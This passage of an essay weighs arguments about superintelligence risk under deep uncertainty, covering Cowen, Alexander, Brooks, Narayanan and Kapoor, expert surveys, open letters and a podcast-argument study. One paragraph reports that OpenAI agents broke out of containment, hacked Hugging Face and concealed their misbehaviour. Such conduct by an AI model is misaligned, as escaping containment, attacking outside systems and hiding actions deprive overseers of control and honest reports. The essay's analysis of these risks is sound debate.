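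Critics say the preference is irrational. A yellow ball loses under both A and B and wins under both C and D, so it can't be a reason to prefer either bet in a pair. Without yellow, both choices are between red and black, so anyone who prefers red in the first choice should prefer it in the second. The statistician L. J. Savage held that a rational person acts as if every event had a numerical probability, and Milton Friedman followed him in rejecting any valid distinction between risk and uncertainty.

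Sunstein disagrees. He says one can infer probabilities from anybody's choices, including those of his two Labradors when they hear a mysterious noise, but that this doesn't show the numbers are well founded. He gives the example of an urn with 250 blue and green balls in an unknown proportion. You receive $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and pay $1,000 if you draw a green one. You can agree to draw, but nobody can learn from your decision how many of the balls are blue.

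Both sides have a point, and the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety* suggest how they might be reconciled. A critic of deep uncertainty proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, with the bettor safe in another reality. Refusing this bet would be absurd, so nobody is completely without probabilities. The post's author replied that he might refuse bets near even odds but become more willing to bet as the odds moved further from even. Someone who had a range of probabilities in mind and no way to narrow it would behave the same way.

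Suppose the probability of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 20%, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, and a delay is a loss of 1. Someone judges each option by the probability that makes it look worst, which is 20% in every case. Going ahead has an expected loss of 200. A delay that removes half the risk has an expected loss of 101, and a delay that removes a hundredth of the risk has an expected loss of 199. This person would choose either delay over going ahead, as if the probability were simply 20%.

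But people are also unsure what a delay would do. If a delay might shift the work to less careful developers and raise the risk by a hundredth, the worst expected loss from delaying is 203, and the same aversion to ambiguity now favours going ahead.

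## Unpredictability as a reason for dismissal

Some people agree that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do and conclude, for different reasons, that its dangers deserve little weight. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks nobody has ever foreseen the effects of a great technology and that people should go ahead and adapt. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that believers can credit a machine with any power they like if they never state its limits. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the probabilities people quote are too unreliable for governments to use. Other critics regard the singularity as a religious idea whose predicted dates keep passing.

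### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen published his argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a reprint of the post, writes that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country was dominant, and technology never changed radically. He thinks AI will end this and that hardly anyone is prepared. From there he argues roughly as follows:

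1. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what they would bring, and nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either.
2. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, including those in which AI kills everyone.
3. The old stability is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep it.
4. AI offers immense benefits, and a country that holds back may get the upheaval without them.
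5. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen expects AI to cause a great deal of harmful disruption, and he has funded some research on making AI do what people want. But he objects to people arguing themselves into expecting extinction. He thinks people get gloomier the longer they reason about an open future, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working. This is plausible psychology and a good reason to distrust long chains of reasoning that end in doom. But it explains only why people might overestimate the risk, not how large the risk is.

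Cowen also considers whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that people can't stay on the ground, because the old stability will end whatever they do about AI. This is the most substantial part of his case, and it resembles Sunstein's point that holding back has risks too. But to show that going ahead is better, Cowen has to compare the likely results of both choices. He predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that waiting would let China shape the technology, and that countries won't cooperate. At least the first of these is a forecast of the longer-term effects of a radical technology, which he says nobody can make.

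Humanity's survival of every technology so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because if one had killed everybody, no one would be left to record it.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is his name for the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He had trouble identifying the strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possibilities.

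Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever kill humanity, so we should assume that AI won't unless someone produces strong evidence. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but it would be odd to conclude that it was harmless. Past cases don't help much either. Counting a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed everyone, gives a risk near zero, while counting the roughly dozen times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor gives a risk near 100%. Anyone who relies on one of these comparisons has to argue that it is the right one, and Cowen doesn't.

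Or perhaps he means that there are so many possible futures that each of them, extinction included, must be improbable. If we list 100 things the aliens might do and only one is to kill us, the risk seems to be 1%, and adding another 100 harmless possibilities halves it. But listing one peaceful outcome and nine ways of being killed gives a risk of 90%. Counting a machine's possible goals to show that it will probably be hostile involves the same mistake. Extinction could also happen in many ways. If there were 200 routes to it, each with a chance of one in a thousand, and no two could happen together, each would be very unlikely but the total risk would be 20%.

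Alexander's last guess is that Cowen assigns zero probability to anything unproven. He compares this to doctors who found no studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told everyone to relax. This is unfair to Cowen, who calls extinction a distant possibility. But "distant" is too vague, because it could describe both 0.01% and 5%, which fall on opposite sides of the 0.2% threshold in the earlier example of a delay that halves the risk.

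Alexander puts his own estimate at 33%, without deriving it in the post. He also proposes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule can't be right as it stands, because someone who knew nothing about how AI would turn out would have to give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", although no two of these can be true together. The rule also divides up the possibilities arbitrarily, into one outcome and everything else, which is a practice Alexander had just criticised.

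Alexander also doesn't address the part of Cowen's essay about the plane and the end of stability. Cowen concluded that going ahead was better than the alternatives, not that everything would be fine, though he never says how likely a disaster is. If a slowdown in America would hand the lead to a less careful country, even someone who accepts a 33% chance of disaster might oppose it. Alexander doesn't discuss whether a slowdown would work.

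A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, another reply to the essay, draws a distinction missing from both the reply and the essay, between predicting a specific failure and predicting a technology's long-term effects. Engineers can often tell that a particular reactor design might melt down, even when the long-term effects of nuclear power are hard to predict. The printing press contributed to religious wars through what millions of people did with books over several generations. A superintelligence might cause harm more directly, like a reactor, and soon after its makers switched it on. Cowen accepts that people can predict short-term effects, though imperfectly. Whether they can predict those of a superintelligence depends on how well they understand the machine and its goals.

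Cowen argued differently in May 2023. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the worriers needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world. This position is easier to defend than "radical agnosticism", because one can find an argument unconvincing without holding that nobody could make a good one. But it requires him to engage with the arguments in detail, which his essay advised against.

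### Machines without stated limits

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2017, Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, criticized arguments about future technology whose limits we can't know. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton had explained optics and gravity, but he would have no idea how the phone worked, so he wouldn't know what it couldn't do. He might expect it to run forever without recharging, as a prism does. Having seen it give light without fire, he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

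Brooks thinks people are in Newton's position when they talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. When he debates whether to fear it, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this isn't an argument. If nobody says what the machine can't do, no observation can count against any claim about it, and believing in it is a matter of faith.

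The complaint is fair. Suppose a critic says that people could cut off the machine's power or keep it off the internet, or that it would need factories to build anything. If the believer always answers that a superintelligence would find a way round the problem, the critic learns only that the believer has defined the machine as one that always wins.

Some believers avoid this by stating limits. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, give a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, so better data could prove them wrong. Known science also limits what a machine can do, even one that nobody understands. Newton could have predicted how fast the phone would fall without knowing what it was for.

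Treating unknown limits as low ones is also a mistake. Newton would have been wrong about the lead and gold, but just as wrong to decide that such a small object couldn't do much. Brooks writes that the properties of AGI are completely unknown, yet he predicts that superintelligence won't arrive suddenly. He expects somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines to come first, and merely annoying ones before those, giving people plenty of experience. That is one of the better reasons for staying calm, but it depends on a forecast of how fast machine intelligence will grow, which is the point in dispute over the intelligence explosion. He can't support that forecast by pointing out how little anyone knows.

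### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using guesses about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, though not to people making them. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Forecasters whose estimates lead to restrictions must therefore explain those estimates to the public, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

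One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at similar drivers, and defining "similar" differently might change the estimate by about 20%. Extinction by AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. The third way is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

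Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, tried to persuade one another. Few changed their minds, though they could earn money by persuading others. They gave these estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
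| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't decide which forecaster to trust by comparing their records. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates rare risks, but this affects only about one forecast in a hundred and worsens the score only slightly each time. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better, and under another, around a trillion. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls something impossible that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

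This is a strong case against treating any one of these numbers as a measurement, but unreliable numbers can be good enough for a decision. In the delay example, the threshold for a delay that halves the risk is 0.2%. The median superforecaster's estimate is above that, as are the estimates of at least three-quarters of the AI experts, so most participants should favour the delay. If the delay removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold is 10%, and most participants should oppose it because their estimates are lower. It matters who is right when the threshold falls between the two groups' estimates. For a delay that removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1%, and the typical AI expert and the typical superforecaster would disagree.

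Better forecasts of extinction wouldn't show how much a delay reduces the risk. One reader of the essay pointed out that governments need to know what effect a policy would have, and that they can't learn this from a probability of doom. One can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business.

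Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom, while Wasil and colleagues put it on companies that expose others to danger. Both principles are respectable, and our ignorance about the risk is no reason to prefer either one.

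They still argue that governments should adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they also forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. If they are right, there is less to fear, but that reassurance comes from their own forecast, not from the unreliability of other people's.

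A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus wrote *A case for nuanced risk assessment* in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for well-defined intermediate milestones. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, and they thought the forecast meant little for policy.

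### How far the experts disagree

Individual experts are even further apart than the groups in the tournament. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% for a catastrophe caused by AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts it below 1%. To move someone from 1% to 99%, evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. Nobody has evidence like that, so most of the gap probably comes from the two men's different assumptions. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability can't justify his figure, since 99% is itself a very confident prediction.

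LeCun gave his reasons in June 2023, when he called the threat "preposterously ridiculous". According to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, LeCun had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people. But he said the machines would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people wouldn't build a system if they realised it wasn't safe. He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Turbojets became very safe, but engineers could learn from the ones that failed. The comparison supports his argument only if people would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence, and this is one of the points the two sides dispute.

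Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might develop drives for self-preservation and control. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and those who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least.

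Field suggests that some sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions barely changed, which is hard to explain if they were sceptical only because they hadn't heard the arguments. About nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer the survey.

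The larger surveys have different problems. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of them gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes the finding that 41% to 51% put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW in 2026 that the median was about 10%, which is consistent with the results for the wording that produced the highest answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people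 who already believed in existential risk.

Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of them didn't name the existential threat. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that seem certain.

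Forecasts also depend on who is asked. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* notes that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The same caution applies to some well-known warnings of September 2026. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Both work closely with the most advanced systems, so their alarm is some evidence, but their position doesn't make the 10% figure any better founded.

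Expected dates vary just as much. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Under that definition, about 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and about 4% thought it impossible. More than half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Only 6% thought superintelligence already existed, while 13% thought it might take more than 25 years.

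Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. Yet 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not plausible at all. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. With 103 respondents, none of these figures is precise, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that one can't derive a probability of extinction from them. But they make it hard for a government to claim that researchers have ruled out the danger.

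### A religious idea with missed dates

Eden reports that many critics view the singularity as a religious idea, and that it is mocked as the "rapture of the nerds". It resembles a religious prophecy in that a superior being arrives within the believers' lifetimes, ordinary history ends, and people either live for ever or perish. Eden replies that critics often attack the plots of films instead of the hypotheses, and sometimes attribute those plots to authors who reject them.

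Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Newton was very interested in the occult and never separated chemistry from alchemy, but astronomers test his law of gravity by watching planets. If Chalmers's premises are true and nothing intervenes, superintelligence will come even if everyone who believes in it does so out of fear of death.

The comparison does give some reason to doubt beliefs based on testimony. If people would announce the end of history in every generation, whether or not it was near, the fact that some are announcing it now is no evidence that it is near. Someone who fears superintelligence only because many clever people do should therefore take the comparison seriously, but it doesn't affect someone who has examined the premises.

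Missed dates are better evidence against superintelligence than the idea's origins are, but weaker evidence than critics suppose. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will never come and a 50% chance that it will come within a century, with a 5% chance for each decade. If three decades pass without it, the chance that it will ever come falls to 41%, because some of the times when it could have come have passed. But the chance that it will come in the next decade rises from 5% to 5.9%. Missed dates count more heavily against people who were more confident of them. If we had instead thought that superintelligence, should it come at all, was 90% likely to come within thirty years, the same three decades would cut the overall chance from 50% to 9%.

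Missed dates can also count against the reasoning behind them. Vinge relied on a hardware trend that mostly continued, so his miss suggests that hardware wasn't the only obstacle. Trends can also stop. Brooks used to show sponsors that the storage on an iPod had grown from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, doubling almost every year. Ten more years of annual doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone of 2017 had 256. The growth stopped because people already had room for all their music and videos.

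Sceptics have also got dates wrong. AI Impacts found that in the fourteen months between its previous survey and its 2023 survey, researchers' average forecasts for human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question. The researchers were probably badly wrong in at least one of the two surveys. Brooks, who complains about exaggerated predictions, also thinks people tend to underestimate technology in the long run. For example, the American military started launching GPS satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used it for its intended purpose in 1991. People now depend on it for things its designers never imagined. In 2017 Brooks thought people were probably underestimating the long-term prospects of AI in the same way.

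### Limits that AI has since passed

Of these writers, Brooks relied most on what AI couldn't do at the time. He wrote in 2017 that a program that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in the park" had no chance of working out whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. He also thought the field was mostly stuck on problems of common sense that were at least fifty years old. Today's systems write software, carry out tasks on their own and help with AI research, as TimesLIVE notes. His judgement that AI was still very narrow is therefore out of date, but his point about magic still applies to any machine whose limits nobody states.

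He has since made claims that are harder to refute. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as denying that we are on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. A machine that writes good code doesn't refute this as long as companies still employ programmers.

LeCun's appeal to an off switch has held up less well. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology and that the agents concealed their misbehaviour. A switch might still have stopped them, but someone has to know when to use it, which is harder when a system hides what it is doing.

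Cowen assumed from the start that AI would transform the world, so his argument never depended on AI being weak. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a lack of evidence, which they say could change in theory. With enough incidents like the one at Hugging Face, researchers might be able to estimate how often advanced systems escape control. They could not use those incidents to estimate how often an escape would end in extinction, so the objection to that estimate is as strong as it was in 2024.

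## How warnings about superintelligence are worded

People usually learn about superintelligence from a famous scientist's remark or an open letter signed by well-known people, rather than from Chalmers's premises or Yampolskiy's proof. These warnings are usually too short to contain much argument, so much of their effect depends on how they are worded and who makes them.

In May 2014 the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In October Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

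The best-known warning of the following decade is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

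Three more texts appeared in 2025. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that the future could be vastly better than the present. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released a statement against building superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) gives the statement's wording and the signatories' comments.

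| Text | Unknown | Certain, or nearly so | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking to the BBC, 2014 | Whether the end of the human race will follow | A full AI would redesign itself ever faster, and people couldn't keep up | No request |
| Musk at MIT, 2014 | Whether AI is really the biggest threat (he was guessing) | People who summon demons fail to control them | Some national or international oversight |
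| Extinction statement, 2023 | How large the risk is | The risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war | Governments and others should give it priority |
| Altman, June 2025 | How far machines can go beyond human intelligence | The takeoff has started, and people will adapt | Developers should solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | What the machine will do, step by step | Everyone dies if anyone builds it with anything like present methods | Everyone should stop |
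| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | How to control a superintelligence | Leading experts expect one in less than ten years | Governments should prohibit it until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

### Horizons and dates

Altman nearly reverses Vinge's image of the future as a wall that hides what lies beyond it. He writes that humanity is already past the horizon and that things are "much less weird" than one might expect. He predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and near the end of the essay he says that most of the path ahead is "now lit". He keeps the black-hole comparison only in the sense that nobody can turn back.

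The black hole comparison suits Altman better than it first seems to, because someone who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. He likewise says that exponential progress looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. But anyone who crosses the horizon will reach the centre, however calm the crossing was. The manageable feel of AI's early stages is therefore poor evidence about the later ones.

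Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that new research suggested Altman might be right. Altman was more careful, writing that present tools help people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without help. This early form of feedback isn't obviously a point of no return, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it was still too weak to sustain itself fifteen months later.

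A near date makes a forecast urgent and lets people check it. Altman expected systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and said that useful robots "may" arrive in 2027. The experts Hardin refers to will have been wrong if there is no superintelligence by late 2035. The 2023 extinction statement has no date, so people can neither refute it by waiting nor use it to decide how soon to act. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid giving a date in their book's title by stating only what follows if someone builds superintelligence.

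### Aliens, demons and farmers

Warnings about superintelligence usually compare it to a more intelligent species. In their article in *The Independent*, the four scientists imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would simply reply that we'd leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI. Hawking told the BBC that people evolve too slowly to compete with a machine that could redesign itself.

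These comparisons add an unstated premise about harm. A demon is malevolent by definition, so Musk's audience didn't need to ask why a machine would do harm. In Hawking's version the harm comes from rivalry, because species that need the same land and food can drive each other out. Machines might compete with people in this way, but only if their goals required the resources people need. The alien comparison assumes the least, because the visitors could be friendly, and it supports only making some preparations before they arrive.

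Altman uses a comparison that ends well for the less knowledgeable party. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and play games to entertain ourselves. Altman hopes that we would find the jobs of a thousand years from now just as fake. The farmer couldn't have understood the modern world any better than we could understand the aliens, but we know that his descendants have plenty to eat. A reader who feels reassured by the farmer and frightened by the aliens is responding to how the two stories end, and nobody knows how superintelligence will turn out.

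### The authority of the signatories

The extinction statement gives no reasons and no probability, so its force comes from the signatures. Altman's and Amodei's matter most because their companies build the systems. Businesspeople seldom say that their product might kill everyone, so readers take it as an admission. Russell did so in 2025, in a comment that Hardin quotes. He described the proposal as a simple request for proper safeguards, since the developers themselves see "a significant chance" that the technology will wipe people out.

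Developers know more than outsiders about how they train their systems and how those systems fail. But they have no experience with machines far more capable than today's, so their authority on that subject is weaker than it looks.

The Future of Life Institute relied instead on a broad range of signatories, including Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and put the total at more than 50,000. Of the four scientists who wrote in *The Independent* in 2014, Russell and Wilczek signed, and Tegmark is the institute's president. The variety of signatories is some evidence that a prohibition could win public support, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, since few of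 them have studied the question.

A coalition this broad also needs a statement that its members can interpret differently. In Hardin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence completely unnecessary. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". However, the statement itself is a call for a prohibition, the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter, and Bloomberg called it a ban in a headline. People can sign whether they expect scientists to reach a consensus in ten years or never.

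Tegmark was less careful than the statement when he said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll in which 5% wanted the technology as quickly as possible. In the same poll, 64% wanted superhuman AI held back until proven safe or never built, which leaves about 31% who took neither position.

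### Unknowable and fatal, or unknowable and splendid

Among the institute's signatories, the actor Stephen Fry came closest to the plain contradiction in the popular singularity argument. Hardin quotes him as calling superintelligence an "unknowable and highly risky goal", which would "by definition" produce a power that people could neither understand nor control. Calling an unknown thing risky is not a contradiction if it means that the thing might turn out badly. But "by definition" is unjustified, because the press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and nothing in that definition concerns control. If Fry were right, scientists could never agree that superintelligence was controllable, so the exception in the statement he signed could never apply and the ban would be permanent.

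Altman can hardly imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he is confident of a good outcome and expects new wonders at an immense rate. He argues that people have always adapted to new tools and found new things to want, so they will again, even if nobody can say which tools or wants these will be. It can be reasonable to forecast a general pattern without the details, but this forecast assumes that history will remain a guide, and past an event horizon in Vinge's sense it no longer is. Altman also makes the good outcome depend on conditions, which he mentions only briefly. They include good governance and a solution to the alignment problem, meaning a reliable way to make AI systems act on what people really want.

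In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts, then objected that Altman was trying to convince readers everything will be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". The two may disagree less about what a good outcome requires than about how likely people are to achieve it. Altman's title and his closing wish, that humanity may scale "uneventfully through superintelligence", suggest that the hard part is nearly over.

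Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess engine Stockfish to resolve the contradiction between calling superintelligence unpredictable and predicting its outcome. It is easier to foresee that Stockfish will win than which moves it will play. The example alone doesn't support their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they write only that smart machines will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". The title also depends on the claim that developers using present methods can't choose the destination, and that most destinations leave no room for people.

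*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a more certain title than its premises allow, unless a reader is nearly sure both that a superintelligence would get what it aims at and that its aim would be fatal to people. Someone who is 99% sure of the first and 80% sure of the second should put the chance of death at about 79%. That would be reason enough to stop, even without certainty that everyone would die.

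The older warnings avoid the contradiction by claiming less. Hawking said that AI "could" end the human race, and the 2023 statement mentions only a "risk". ABC11, which carried an Associated Press report, is similarly cautious. It answers the question of how reasonable it is to fear an AI catastrophe with "No one knows", and adds that no estimate of the likelihood is widely accepted. It can therefore describe several routes to disaster without predicting any of them. Anyone who also demands action needs some version of the precautionary argument, which is too long to fit in a single sentence.

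### The premises people leave out

People say more in a long interview than in an open letter, so interviews should show which premises the letters omit. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for these premises in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many of the best-known optimists and pessimists about AI. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the authors revised it in September 2026.

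The study used three language models. The first divided each transcript into topics. The other two separately summarised what the guest said about AI and broke it down into conclusions and premises. The first model then compared their work and produced a final version. It sorted the premises into five types, which were current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and moral judgements. Where a guest's stated premises didn't lead to the conclusion, the models supplied the missing ones, assuming the guest was trying to be coherent. The December version found 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Nearly 96% of the chains of reasoning behind them had at least one unstated premise.

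For the topic of extinction, Truong and colleagues paired each of 26 optimistic conclusions with each of 43 pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest point at which the two chains conflicted. Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, parted over whether people can control AI through its design or whether controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Across 1,072 pairs that truly disagreed, the split began as follows:

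| Where the disagreement began | Share of pairs | Expected from how common such premises were |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 37% | 28% |
| Forecasts | 27% | 15% |
| Current facts | 19% | 38% |
| Definitions | 17% | 4% |
| Moral judgements | 1% | 15% |

Disputes about causes were mostly about what the study calls design against emergence. Optimists tended to treat an AI system as something engineers make and can adjust, while pessimists tended to think its important properties emerge in ways its makers can't anticipate. The pessimists' view is a milder form of the event-horizon claim, and it suggests that unpredictability is close to the centre of the disagreement and not just a figure of speech in the warnings.

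These percentages are less reliable than 1,072 pairs would suggest, because each pessimistic conclusion appears in up to 26 pairs and one unusual guest can affect many of them. The revised analysis allows for this and uses more conclusions, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Causes and forecasts still start more disputes than expected, but definitions no longer do. Agreement among the three models also doesn't show that their readings of the interviews are correct, since they could share a mistake.

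The method may partly explain why there was almost no moral disagreement. Guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in. For Yampolskiy, the models added "Humanity being destroyed is bad", which hardly anyone would dispute. Guests debating the size of the risk also had little reason to discuss who should bear it or whether people alive today count for more than future generations, though arguments for and against delay depend on those moral questions.

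Guests in these interviews cited unpredictability both to warn about superintelligence and to dispute such warnings. In the revised catalogue, four guests argued that a superintelligence could think in ways humans can't imagine, so people would fail to see the danger. Two others used computational irreducibility, the idea Yampolskiy cites in support of his proof, to argue that extinction scenarios are too simple to be believed. Both groups agree that simple forecasts fail for complex systems, but they disagree about whether the people making such forecasts are those who expect ruin or those who expect control.

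In the catalogue, four of the pessimistic chains followed the plot of *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, in which creations attack their makers, while fourteen were about capable machines whose goals don't match human welfare. Two guests argued that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to see one as the natural next step. Another argued that the media's interest in a future uprising draws attention away from harm that AI does now. Truong and colleagues report these as opinions and didn't test them. Testing whether films cause the fear would require comparing people who have seen them with similar people who haven't.

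### Fear as advertising

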